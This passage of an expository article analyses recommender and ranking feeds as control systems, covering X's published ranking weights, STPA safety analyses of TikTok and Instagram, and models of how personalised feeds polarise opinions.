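# Recommender and ranking models as controllers of user behavior and public discourse

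## How a ranked feed works and what it means to call it a controller

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a large collection. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, and social media platforms use them to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees when opening the app. In a ranked feed, a learned component called the ranking model scores the available posts for each user and sets their order. The scores are based on engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes engagement as behavior that supposedly correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A platform can count clicks exactly, but it has to assume that they were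 worth something to the person clicking.

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with devices, such as thermostats and autopilots, that act on something, measure the result and act again. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat the feed the same way. The ranking influences people, the platform records their reactions, and those reactions shape both the next ranking and the next version of the model. How well the comparison fits depends on how a post reaches a user's screen.

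### One post on its way into a feed

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its recommendation code in any detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) works through the 2025 version and traces the path of one reply from an account with a paid blue checkmark to a viewer who does not follow that account.

When the viewer opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the viewer follows and partly from strangers. The strangers' posts come from about 35 separate sources, one of which supplies the reply. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. The software then attaches information to each remaining post, such as the author's verification status and a similarity score between post and viewer. The ranking model predicts 15 probabilities for the reply,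 one for each kind of reaction the viewer might have, and a weighted sum of the 15 gives a base score. Under the default settings, the software multiplies this score by 0.75 because the author is a stranger and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the base score. The software then sorts the posts and applies some optional filters for spam and violence. If the reply has scored high enough, it appears in the timeline alongside advertisements and account suggestions.

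Gathering candidates has to be cheap, because the collection runs to millions of posts. The standard method, according to De Pasquale and colleagues, is a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers p_u, a second turns the item into a list q_i, and the system retrieves the items for which the inner product p_u · q_i is largest. A slower and more exact model then ranks only what this first pass has found. They write its output as a scoring function

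s(u, i, c),

the predicted utility of showing item i to user u in context c, where the context may include the time of day, the device and recent activity. On X the utility is a weighted sum over reactions:

s(u, i, c) = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(u, i, c).

Here Pₖ is the predicted probability that the user reacts in the k-th way, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that reaction.

In the 2025 code every weight stood at zero, a placeholder for values that X kept to itself. On 13 August 2026 X published working values. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian trade-press report, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. Take three posts, with invented probabilities and, to keep the sum short, only these four reactions:

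| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copied link) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike timetable from a newspaper the viewer follows | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.263 |
| Political taunt from a stranger | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.00030 | 0.195 |
| Holiday photo from a friend | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.168 |

The photo is by far the most likely to earn a like, but it ranks last before the multiplier for strangers is applied. That multiplier cuts the taunt's score to 0.146, so the final order is timetable, photo, taunt. Different weights would produce a different feed from the same predictions.

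The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of reactions the post has collected. Some readers had concluded from the weight on reports that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added this clarification the next day, Antipov writes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect a post's score. These values may not last, since platforms change such weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, written after the platform's first code release in 2023.

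### Ranking systems in 2025 and 2026

X replaced the model in January 2026 with Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network that underlies large language models) adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. According to the code's documentation (X, 2026), Phoenix uses the sequence of a viewer's past reactions to predict how that viewer will react to each candidate post. It scores each post separately, so the other posts in the batch do not affect the result. Later steps then take the other posts into account. In the August configuration, one step lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to no less than a quarter of its original value, and another reorders the list so that neighboring posts are less alike.

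According to the documentation, X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may well be true of the model's inputs, but it is less true of how X uses the model's predictions. People at X still choose the weights on those predictions, the multiplier for posts from strangers and a boost for authors with few followers.

The evidence here is thinner for other platforms. De Pasquale and colleagues report that social feeds and shopping pages commonly follow the same sequence: they score a large set of items, keep the top ones, and show them in descending order. They also report that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would choose recommendations for their long-run results, remain largely experimental. Language models are moving into ranking elsewhere too. Bekavac and Mayer cite Mark Zuckerberg's statement on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter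 of 2025 that the company is working on merging language models with the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Even X's code release does not fully show how its feed works. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers could exploit them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

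### The vocabulary of control

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, say 20 degrees. In control theory, the thermostat is the controller, the part of a system that uses feedback about another part to choose actions that influence it. The room is the controlled process, switching the heating on or off is the control action, and the thermometer reading is the feedback. A controller also needs a process model, which represents the process's current state and how it responds to actions. In a thermostat, this is just the latest reading and a built-in rule that heating makes the room warmer. The thermostat and the room form a closed loop, because each action affects the readings that determine later actions. A heater on a timer has no such loop, since it runs from six to eight in the morning even if the room is already warm.

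In a feed, the ranking model takes the thermostat's place, and the ranking it shows to a user is the control action. The controlled process is people: their behavior, their opinions and the discussion among them. Engagement is the feedback. The process model consists of the record of a user's past reactions together with the learned parameters that turn this record into predictions. (The safety-engineering method STPA uses these same terms to search for hazards.)

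A ranked feed differs from a thermostat in at least two ways. A thermostat has a target temperature, whereas the scoring formula only rewards reactions and doesn't specify what state a user should end up in. A thermostat also works by negative feedback, pushing deviations back towards the target. De Pasquale and colleagues find several positive feedback loops in recommender systems, where a deviation amplifies itself. For example, a popular post gets more exposure and collects more reactions, so the model scores it as even more relevant.

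Two equations make the description exact. Let x(t) be the state of a user at time t (interests, opinions, habits), r(t) the ranking shown, and y(t) the user's recorded reactions. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t)).

The first equation gives the user's next state as a function f of the present state and the ranking, and the second gives the user's reactions as a function g of the same two variables. De Pasquale and colleagues write a pair of this form for users and analogous pairs for creators and the recommender. The recommender's pair closes the loop. Its state is its predictive model, its input is the users' reactions, and its output is the next ranking.

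Suppose a user with a mild interest in cycling sees three cycling clips and watches two of them to the end. The function g describes this response, and f describes whether a week later she cares more about cycling or has had enough of it. The platform cannot observe x directly and must infer it from y.

The scoring function s(u, i, c) is built from estimates of g. It predicts what the user will do on seeing a post, but nothing in X's published formula represents what the user will be like afterwards. The feed's process model therefore covers g but not f, so the feed can move x without any component having computed that it would. Whether it does move x depends on f. If people's interests and opinions develop regardless of r(t), ranking decides little beyond what they click today, and "controller" overstates its role. If r(t) has a real effect in f, ranking helps produce the preferences it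 then serves. Reading the code cannot settle which of these is closer to the truth, because f describes how people change.

### Engagement at two speeds

Suppose the viewer in the earlier example copies the link to the strike timetable. That one reaction has two separate effects on later rankings.

One of them happens almost immediately. For every new request, X's software fetches the viewer's recent engagement history and passes it to the model. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that the January 2026 system processes engagement signals immediately. The next ranking, seconds later, may therefore contain more transport news. The model has received a different input while its parameters have stayed the same. In control terms, it has updated its estimate of one user's state. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that the repository contains a persistent representation of each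 user, so the model can use more than recent reactions.

The other effect takes longer. The platform logs what it showed and what the viewer did, and the pair becomes a training example. Over days or weeks, engineers train the next model on such examples, which changes the parameters and therefore the rankings shown to people who never saw the timetable. This feedback changes the controller's rule for choosing actions. A thermostat would work this way only if its manufacturer rebuilt it every few weeks from the temperature records of the houses it had been heating. Research on performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the population whose behavior it predicts, starts from this slower loop.

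According to De Pasquale and colleagues, ranking decisions happen over seconds to minutes, while changes in users' opinions and creators' decisions to quit happen over weeks or months. When a model is retrained over weeks, its users may therefore be changing during the same period. If next month's logs look different, the cause may be the new model, users changing on their own, or the old model's effect on users.

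### Testing the model by itself

Developers mostly check a ranking model with component-level tests, which evaluate the model by itself on a fixed set of data. The most common test measures accuracy on held-out logs. Developers set aside part of the recorded engagement, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with what users did in the held-out part. If the model gave each of 10,000 posts a like probability of 0.2, about 2,000 should have received a like. This approach became more common with the Netflix Prize, a competition from 2006 to 2009 that measured predictive accuracy on test data. Earlier researchers had often combined accuracy measurements with user studies of trust and satisfaction.

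Accuracy tests take few resources, put no user at risk, and catch errors that matter. With a weight of −234, an error of 0.001 in the predicted probability of a report shifts a post's score by 0.234, more than the holiday photo's whole score.

A second kind of component-level test applies a fairness measure to one snapshot of the rankings. A common choice is exposure, the visibility that a group of items receives. For a group G it is

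Exposure(G) = (1/|U|) Σᵤ Σₖ π(k) · 1[Rᵤ[k] ∈ G],

where U is the set of users, π(k) is the probability that a user looks at position k, and the last factor equals 1 if the item at position k of user u's list belongs to G and 0 otherwise. If 90 percent of viewers see the first position, 50 percent the second and 30 percent the third, the two followed accounts in the example have an exposure of 1.4 between them and the stranger has 0.3. Such a measure finds what accuracy cannot. Attention concentrates at the top of a list, so small differences in score can become large differences in visibility even when every prediction is right.

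Both tests hold the population fixed. The users in a log reacted to the rankings of an earlier model, and a new model cannot change how they reacted or what they wanted. In the notation above, the accuracy test compares an estimate of g with recorded values of y, and the exposure measure describes r at one moment, so neither includes f.

In a small worked example by De Pasquale and colleagues, two groups of 100 users each like the first of three creators best, and a third group of 10 users likes the second creator best. Each user sees one item. A recommender with perfect knowledge of these preferences gives everybody their favorite, and each group gets a utility of 0.9. But the second creator gets only 10/210 of the exposure, just under 5 percent, and in this model creators whose share is well below 10 percent almost always leave. Once the second creator leaves, the small group's best remaining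 option has a utility of 0.2. An accuracy test would have found nothing wrong with this recommender at any point. An exposure measure would have recorded the 5 percent share, but not that the creator was about to leave because of it. The threshold is an assumption of the model, so the example is not evidence about any real platform.

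## Drawing the feed as a control structure

The recommender in the three-creator example lost the creator whom ten users liked best, even though it predicted every preference correctly and no part of it was broken. Safety engineers have long studied failures of this kind in aircraft and power plants, and researchers have recently begun to apply one of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to social media feeds.

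### Accidents without a broken part

From the 1940s on, engineers looked for the causes of accidents mainly in broken parts and human errors, and traced the chain of events that followed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recount in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) that this approach missed new types of hazard once systems contained a lot of software. In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed another model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how people, machines and their surroundings interact. In this model, accidents result from inadequate control, when a system lacks a safety constraint it needs or fails to enforce one.

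Suppose a thermostat hangs beside a fireplace. On a freezing night someone lights a fire, the thermostat measures 22 degrees and turns off the heating, so a water pipe in the attic freezes and bursts. The thermostat and the boiler both worked. The accident happened because the controller's process model, which used one reading as the temperature of the whole house, was wrong.

STPA, which Leveson and John Thomas developed from STAMP, is a procedure for finding such faults in advance. It has four steps:

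1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is damage to something people value, such as a dry house. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions, such as unheated pipes in a hard frost. Each hazard yields a constraint, in this case that the heating must keep every pipe above zero.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with arrows for control actions and feedback. The controllers with the most authority go at the top.
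3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. An action can cause a hazard when the controller withholds it, when the controller gives it, when it comes too early, too late or out of order, or when it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why a safe command would have no effect. In the house, the explanation is a sensor in the wrong place.

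A description of an unsafe control action always includes its context. For example, turning off the heating is harmless in May but unsafe when the attic pipes are close to freezing.

### The ranking model as controller

Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, apply this way of thinking to the loop between a recommender and a single user. As in the previous section, they treat the algorithm as the controller and the user as the controlled process. They then review four conditions for controlling any process, taken from Leveson and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, and compare a car's autopilot with "Up-Next", a recommender that picks the next thing to read.

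The goal condition requires an objective together with safety constraints. An autopilot should reach the destination efficiently without breaking traffic law. For Up-Next the objective is just as clear, since it is a click, but the constraints are hard to define. One might be that recommendations should not make the user more depressed. In the notation of the previous section, a controller with both parts would choose rankings to

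maximize Σₜ E[V(y(t))] subject to h(x(t)) ≤ 0 for every t,

where V is the value the platform places on the recorded reactions, and h(x) is positive whenever the user's state is worse than some agreed limit. X's published formula has no counterpart to h. Its weight of −234 on reports may look like a constraint, but it works as a price. A 5 percent chance of a reply adds 0.25 to a post's score, which more than pays for a 0.1 percent chance of a report.

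Liu and Dean trace one real failure to this condition. Ali and colleagues showed in 2019 that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender, partly because of its own predictions of relevance. Showing ads to the people most likely to click conflicts with American law against discrimination in housing and employment, and the objective did not account for that law.

The action condition requires that the controller be able to affect the process. Steering has a clear effect on a car's path. The effect of a recommendation is harder to define, because a recommendation only changes the information in front of the user, who also gets information from friends, newspapers and other apps.

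The two examples differ most in the model condition. A process model needs a definition of the state, a rule for how the state changes, and enough data to estimate that rule. For a car, the state includes position and speed, the rule comes from physics, and engineers can build the car so that simple approximations hold. For a reader, it is unclear whether the state should include only what she wants at the moment or also her mood and long-term goals. Nobody knows the form of the rule f either, such as whether it is linear or stays the same over time. A black-box model can still predict clicks well enough to increase them, which may be why recommenders appear to work.

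Observability concerns what the controller can infer from its feedback. Engineers can add sensors to a car, but a feed mostly records clicks and watch time. One user might watch twenty clips because she enjoys them, and another might watch the same twenty because he cannot sleep. Their recorded reactions y would be identical even though their states x differ. If twenty more clips would please the first user and exhaust the second, the platform could not predict this from watch time alone. Psychologists measure happiness and mood with questionnaires, but Liu and Dean consider these questionnaires too imprecise for engineering purposes.

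The contrast somewhat overstates how predictable driving is, because an autopilot shares the road with pedestrians and other drivers, whose behavior physics does not predict either. Liu and Dean call their classification of failures preliminary, and it draws on news reports. Besides the advertising case, it covers Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, which they attribute to a faulty process model, and disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, which they attribute to inadequate feedback.

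They caution that, given human agency and free will, the language of control "is not a perfect fit", and say they do not use it to endorse the possibility or desirability of "mind control". Their four conditions count against mind control, because a controller that cannot define, model or observe a person's state has little chance of bringing the person to a chosen one. It may still change a person's state in ways it did not choose.

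### TikTok and the habit of opening it

Liu and Dean do not carry out a full STPA. Tran (2025) carries out all four steps in *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In April 2025, Tran interviewed 12 female students at Hue University in Vietnam for 30 to 45 minutes each. They tended to open TikTok when they were bored or mentally tired, or when they had time to spare. One compared her use to an addiction and said she would watch on her laptop if she could not use her phone. Another had set a screen-time limit but overrode it when she was absorbed.

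Tran derives three losses from the interviews and earlier literature: users lose time and the capacity to focus, and their identity becomes rigid because they keep seeing the same kind of content. The evidence is uneven. Twelve students can describe how a planned short break became a long one, but they cannot establish that their attention spans have shrunk. Tran concedes that the thesis has no empirical evidence of its own for the losses and takes them from existing research.

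The single hazard is that users respond to boredom, fatigue, stress or free time by using TikTok unreflectively. Although this describes users' behavior, Tran warns against blaming them, because in Leveson's theory hazards arise from interactions between the parts of a system. The matching constraint therefore applies to the system, which must not encourage unreflective use at such times.

In Tran's control diagram, the development team configures two automated controllers. The recommenders choose the content, and the TikTok app runs everything else on the screen, including notifications and message streaks (counts of consecutive days on which two friends have messaged each other). Users are also controllers, but Tran calls them passive because they act only within limits the team has designed. The controlled processes are the user's habit of opening TikTok and her attention once it is open.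 These strengthen each other because the habit brings her back, a long session produces more data, the data help match clips to her tastes, and better clips reinforce the habit.

Tran finds 17 unsafe control actions in this structure:

| Controller | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 10 | It lets users bypass their own screen-time alarms |
| Recommenders | 3 | They favor short content over longer content |
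| Users | 2 | They do not configure screen-time tools, which the application has not shown them |
| Development team | 2 | It relies on engagement metrics to shape the application |

Only three of the 17 entries concern the recommenders, so a flawless ranking model would leave most of the list unchanged. The two entries under "users" are odd because both describe something the application fails to do.

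In Action 13, the recommenders keep showing content that matches a user's preferences after a session has gone on too long. The same clips would have been unobjectionable in the first five minutes. Tran links the action to the hazard and to the losses of time and of a flexible identity, then turns it into a constraint that requires the recommenders to reduce matching content once a session has gone on too long.

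Tran does not say how a recommender would do this. One simple way is to subtract a penalty from the score. Let T be the length of the session, T* the limit, m(u, i) a number between 0 and 1 for how closely item i matches user u's tastes, and λ the size of the penalty. Then

s′(u, i, c) = s(u, i, c) − λ · m(u, i) when T > T*,

and the score stays as it was before the limit. Take a clip with a score of 0.30 and a match of 0.9, and another with a score of 0.22 and a match of 0.3. With λ = 0.2, their scores after the limit are 0.12 and 0.16, so the looser match moves ahead.

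The rule is easy to program, but whether it prevents the loss depends on the user, who may get bored and put the phone down or may scroll for longer in search of something better. If the rule worked, watch time would fall, so it would look like a failure in the engagement logs. That gives the people who maintain the recommenders a reason to remove it. Actions 16 and 17 cover their choices.

In action 16 the development team relies on engagement metrics to decide which user data the recommenders receive and how much weight each kind gets. In action 17 it relies on the same metrics to shape the application. Tran considers these two the root causes of the other 15 and explains them in a single loss scenario. The interface and the automated controllers draw users into long and frequent sessions, so the engagement figures look good. The team uses these figures to guide its next changes and to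 justify them to TikTok's leadership, which cares about engagement because the app is free and earns money from advertising and shopping.

This is a plausible description of the incentives, but the evidence from inside the company is thin. No TikTok employee took part in the study. Tran reconstructed the organization largely from public job advertisements and took much of the account of its priorities from an article by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The constraints derived from actions 16 and 17 are also weak. They forbid the team from relying "solely" on engagement metrics, so a team that added one satisfaction survey and gave it almost no weight would comply.

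### Mental health posts on Instagram

Zanon Brenck (2025), in *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram*, another Delft thesis, applies the same method to a different controlled process, the flow and visibility of misleading mental health content. Users have a larger role here because they post, share and report such content. They are therefore treated as controllers, alongside the algorithm and Instagram's developers and moderators, and Zanon Brenck describes each of the three by its goal, actions, model and observability. Zanon Brenck identifies one loss, a decline in users' mental well-being through repeated exposure to misleading or distressing posts. The initial hazards were that people diagnose or treat themselves based on unverified posts, that the algorithm prioritizes engagement over accuracy, and that financial incentives undermine moderation.

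Zanon Brenck then interviewed ten Brazilians aged 20 to 33, partly by asking them to react to fictional users who made health decisions based on what they saw on Instagram. Several participants worried less about popular falsehoods than about seeing the same kind of post again and again. One man recalled that the posts in his feed had become heavier over several years, until friends asked him to stop forwarding them. Because of these answers, Zanon Brenck rewrote the second hazard as a state in which the algorithm reinforces personal echo chambers and so increases exposure to misleading content.

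The new constraint requires the recommender to introduce contrasting or diverse content periodically. It can fail in all four of the ways STPA lists: the algorithm may introduce no such content, introduce content too similar to what came before, introduce it after repetition has already shaped the user's views, or stop introducing it too early. Tran's list includes no actions that come too early or too late. Zanon Brenck attributes the loss to repetition, so timing matters in a way that it does not for a single impulsive opening of an app.

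The revision also has a drawback, because contrasting posts can be just as false as the ones they interrupt, whereas the original constraint barred the algorithm from promoting posts that reliable health sources had not verified. To address this, Zanon Brenck proposes an "echo chamber breaker" that draws on verified health accounts and that users can also switch on themselves, but nobody has tested it. Nine of the ten participants had or were pursuing a university degree, most came from southeastern Brazil, and none represented Instagram. The analysis also defines the loss as a decline in users' well-being caused by repeated exposure to such posts, so it could hardly have found a different cause.

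The two studies lead to different judgments of some feeds. Two hours of verified videos about anxiety, shown late at night to a student who likes such videos, would satisfy Zanon Brenck's original constraint but break Tran's constraint on long sessions. STPA helps an analyst work from a loss back to its causes, but the analyst has to choose the loss. Rismani and colleagues point out that the method was developed around technologies such as airplanes, where people agree on what is unsafe, while the harms of AI systems are contested and depend on context.

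### Harm without an accident

Leveson's definition of an accident requires an event. A plane crashes at a particular moment, so investigators can ask what state the system was in just before, but there is no particular moment when a student loses her ability to concentrate. In Tran's account, the losses begin after some session and become too severe to simply undo by a later one, but nobody can say which sessions those are.

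A small model makes the difficulty concrete. Let L(n) be the accumulated loss after n sessions, let each session add a fixed amount a, and let a share ρ of the earlier loss remain when the next session starts. Then

L(n+1) = ρ · L(n) + a.

Suppose that a = 1, L starts at zero and a loss above 12 is unacceptable. If 90 percent of the loss remains from one session to the next, L levels off at a/(1 − ρ) = 10 and never reaches the limit. If 95 percent remains, L approaches 20 and passes the limit at the 18th session. Two students with identical logs can therefore end up on opposite sides of the limit. To find Tran's yth session, a researcher would have to measure a and ρ, and someone would have to justify the limit.

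Tran leaves the threshold to experts and instead treats each impulsive use of TikTok as an accident. Each such use strengthens the habit a little, so preventing individual uses should also prevent the habit and the losses that follow. This definition gives STPA the event it needs and directs attention to things a designer can change, such as a notification that arrives while the user is doing something else.

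The workaround is good enough for listing features to examine, but not for ranking them by harm. It counts a video watched in the five minutes between two classes the same as three hours of watching in bed. It also depends on knowing that a use was impulsive, and the log records that a student opened the app at 11:10 p.m., but not whether she had been looking forward to it all day. The problem of setting a threshold also remains, because action 13 concerns sessions that have been "too long" and Tran gives no number of minutes. An analyst would still have to measure the loss to show that removing a feature had reduced it.

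STPA's last step is also difficult to apply to TikTok. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas sorts the causes of unsafe control into four groups: unsafe behavior by the controller, inadequate feedback, faults on the path between command and effect, and faults in the controlled process. Tran uses only the first group, on the grounds that the others mainly concern physical parts that malfunction. TikTok's features do what their designers intended, and a notification is delivered correctly even when it interrupts a student's homework.

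Tran concedes too much here. Feedback can be inadequate even when every sensor works, and Rismani and colleagues include missing feedback loops among the causes an analyst should consider. A loss scenario for action 13 could have the recommenders receive every swipe but no sign that the student wanted to be asleep by eleven. If she has set a sleep reminder, the application has that sign, and the fault is that the recommenders continue anyway, which Tran lists as action 11. Ordinary malfunctions also occur. In one of Zanon Brenck's loss scenarios, a keyword-based moderation filter misses harmful posts because users write them with euphemisms and emojis.

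Deliberate design creates a more serious problem, which better categories would not solve. Airlines and their passengers both want planes to land safely, so an airline has good reason to adopt the constraints an analyst proposes. But if Tran is right about TikTok's revenue, the company would lose money by adopting many of the constraints in the thesis. This is why Tran addresses the recommendations to the Vietnamese government.

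### Who is the controller?

These studies treat different parts of the system as the controller, and that choice determines which faults an analyst is likely to find.

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback | Faults to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | One user | Rankings | The user's reactions | Missing constraints, unobserved effects on the user |
| Development team | The ranking model and all its users | Weights, input data, features | Total engagement | Goals and incentives in the company |
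| User | The recommender | Likes, skips, searches, settings | The feed | Items and settings the user cannot get at |

If the development team is treated as the controller, the ranking model is the tool it uses to act on users. For example, the political taunt ranked last of the three posts in the previous section under X's published weights. If the team doubled the weight on replies from 5 to 10, the taunt would rank first with a score of 0.296, ahead of the timetable at 0.288 and the photo at 0.218. This change would not affect the result of an accuracy test.

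This placement also connects a harm to people who could prevent it, which Rismani and colleagues count among STPA's main benefits. Tran calls the developers' reliance on engagement metrics the root cause but adds that holding them solely responsible would be reductive, because the leadership sets the priorities and the business model rewards them. An analyst can always add another level to the top of a control structure, so what counts as the root cause depends partly on where the analyst stops. The developers also get coarse feedback, because total engagement can rise while a small group of users becomes worse off.

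Reversing the loop makes the user the controller. She has a goal for her feed, acts on the recommender by liking, skipping and searching, and observes what it shows her next. Liu and Dean mention this view in passing and cite *Recommendations and user agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2020), which deals with reachability. An item is reachable for a user if she can get it recommended by changing how she responds to other items.

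For a recommender that scores items by the inner product p_u · q_i, as in the two-tower models of the previous section, a small invented case shows how an item can be out of reach. Let four items have the vectors

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.2, 0.2), D = (−1, −1),

and let the recommender show only the item with the highest score. Item C is a mixture of the others, since C = 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D. For every possible user vector p, its score is therefore the same mixture of their scores:

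p · C = 0.4(p · A) + 0.4(p · B) + 0.2(p · D).

A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it, so C can never outscore all the other items, however the user's behavior changes. If the recommender shows two items, a user with p = (1, 0) gets A with a score of 1 and then C with 0.2, so a longer list can make an otherwise unreachable item reachable.

Even if the predictions for C were exactly right for every user, C would still never appear in the one-item list. The reachability calculation reveals this, while an accuracy test would not. The calculation needs only the model's item vectors and the length of the list, and it requires no assumption about how people change, so it is much easier to carry out than a test of Tran's or Zanon Brenck's constraints.

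It gives an upper limit on the user's control, because it lets her vector p take any value. A real user changes p through her recorded reactions, and a few likes may hardly shift a vector built from years of them. She also needs a roughly correct idea of how the recommender responds. According to research that Tran cites, some TikTok users deliberately interact with videos they do not enjoy to change what they see. One woman in Zanon Brenck's study instead avoided reacting to posts that provoked her, but such posts eventually came back. Not reacting may have been too weak a signal, or the recommender may have been responding to something else she did, and she had no way to find out which.

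## Mathematical models of how ranking moves opinions

The function f describes how a ranking changes a user. X's code does not contain it, and the STPA studies of TikTok and Instagram were done without it. Control theorists who study opinions assume a simple form for f, connect it to a recommender, and calculate how the resulting feedback loop behaves over time. Their results hold only for people who change their minds in the assumed way, but they show under which assumptions a feed pushes opinions apart.

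### One user and two kinds of item

De Pasquale and colleagues use a small model with a single topic, such as a political dispute. A user's opinion x(t) lies between 0 (strong opposition) and 1 (strong support), and r(t) is the stance of the next item on the same scale. Each item pulls the opinion towards itself:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·r(t).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. The feed shows an item at 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else.

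If α = 0.1 and two users start at 0.52 and 0.48, the first sees only items at 1, and her distance from 1 shrinks by a tenth with each item. After ten items that distance is 0.48 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, which puts her near 0.83. The second user sees only items at 0 and ends near 0.17. Although the feed classified both users correctly at every step, the gap between them has grown from 0.04 to about 0.67.

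The result depends on which items the feed can show. If it could show the first user an item at exactly 0.52, the rule would leave her at 0.52 forever. The model therefore fits disputes in which nearly every post takes a side better than topics with many moderate posts.

One remedy is to mix in random items. With probability 1 − ε the feed chooses as before, and with probability ε it draws an item uniformly between 0 and 1. Random items average 0.5, so a user above the threshold now sees items that average 1 − ε/2, and her opinion settles around that value. With ε = 0.2, users settle around 0.9 or 0.1, so making one item in five random narrows the eventual gap between the two groups by only a fifth. Random items can also move users near the middle across the threshold. A user at 0.52 has about a 6 percent chance of dropping below 0.5 after one item, and the feed then starts moving her opinion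 toward the other end.

De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 trials, and found that more randomness lowered both polarization and engagement. They assumed engagement was proportional to x·r. The long-run average of this product over both sides falls from 0.5 without random items to about 0.41 with ε = 0.2.

However, the product is an odd measure of engagement on this scale. It is zero when a user at 0 sees an item at 0, although the two agree perfectly, and for every user above 0 it is largest when the item is at 1. A platform that maximized it would show everybody items at 1 and move the whole population to that end. The simulated trade-off therefore depends on the feed following the 0.5 rule, which does not maximize this measure.

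Random items also waste attention, because many of them interest nobody. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer the ranking with the highest total utility that still gives every viewpoint a minimum exposure. Suppose users see the top three positions with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Two posts that agree with the viewer score 0.8 and 0.6, and one that disagrees scores 0.4. If utility is the sum of each post's score times its probability of being seen, sorting by score gives a utility of 1.14 and the disagreeing post an exposure of 0.3. To raise that exposure to 0.4, the platform can put the post second on half of all visits, which lowers utility by 0.02. Shuffling the whole list on enough visits to reach the same exposure lowers utility by 0.045.

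Long lists have too many possible orders to compare one by one, so the standard solution uses a table of the probabilities that each item appears in each position. Every row and column of the table adds up to 1. Finding the best such table is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any such table is a mixture of ordinary rankings, so the platform can draw one ranking from the mixture at each visit and meet the exposure requirement on average.

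### A recommender that learns from clicks

The feed in the model above knows each user's opinion. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, study a recommender that has only a record of clicks. A user reads headlines about one issue on a news site. Her opinion x now lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes a position p of either +1 or −1. After each headline her opinion becomes

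x(t+1) = a·x(0) + b·x(t) + c·p(t), with a + b + c = 1.

The weight of the opinion she arrived with is a, the weight of her current opinion is b, and the weight of the new headline is c. She clicks with probability ½ + ½·x·p, so a user at 0.3 clicks on 65 percent of the articles on her side and 35 percent of the others. This click rule represents confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer evidence for what one already believes.

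The recommender starts by showing one article of each kind. From then on, it compares the share of clicks each position has received and shows the more successful one with probability 1 − δ. It shows the other with probability δ so that it can detect changes in her taste.

In the simulations, one position usually came to dominate a user's feed. If the dominant position is +1, her average opinion approaches

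(a·x(0) + c·(1 − 2δ)) / (a + c),

and if it is −1, the plus sign in the numerator becomes a minus. Take a user who arrives at 0.3, with a = c = 0.15, b = 0.7 and δ = 0.05. The formulas of Rossi and colleagues give three possible results:

| Feed | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by coin toss (δ = 0.5) | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly +1 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Mostly −1 | −0.30 | 63.5% |

The third row shows that the loop can move a mild +1 supporter to the other side. If −1 articles do well early, the recommender shows more of them, her opinion moves towards them, and they keep attracting more clicks. The platform also loses clicks, because a mostly +1 feed would have earned more. Either kind of feed is possible only for users whose starting opinions are mild enough, between −0.45 and 0.45 when a = 0.2 and c = 0.1.

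The 27 points that the mostly +1 feed gains over a coin toss have two sources. If the user's opinion had stayed at 0.15, matching articles to it would have raised the click rate by only 6.75 points. The other 20.25 points arise because her opinion has moved to 0.60 and she now clicks more readily on what the feed shows. Three quarters of the gain thus comes from the change in her opinion, although the recommender never planned to change it. (A system that did plan ahead could learn to seek out such changes.)

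Rossi and colleagues also derive how the gain in clicks and the distortion of opinion vary together. Write D for the difference between the user's long-run opinion and the one she would have under a coin-toss feed. For a user who starts at 0, the gain in the click rate is

D²·(a + c) / (2c).

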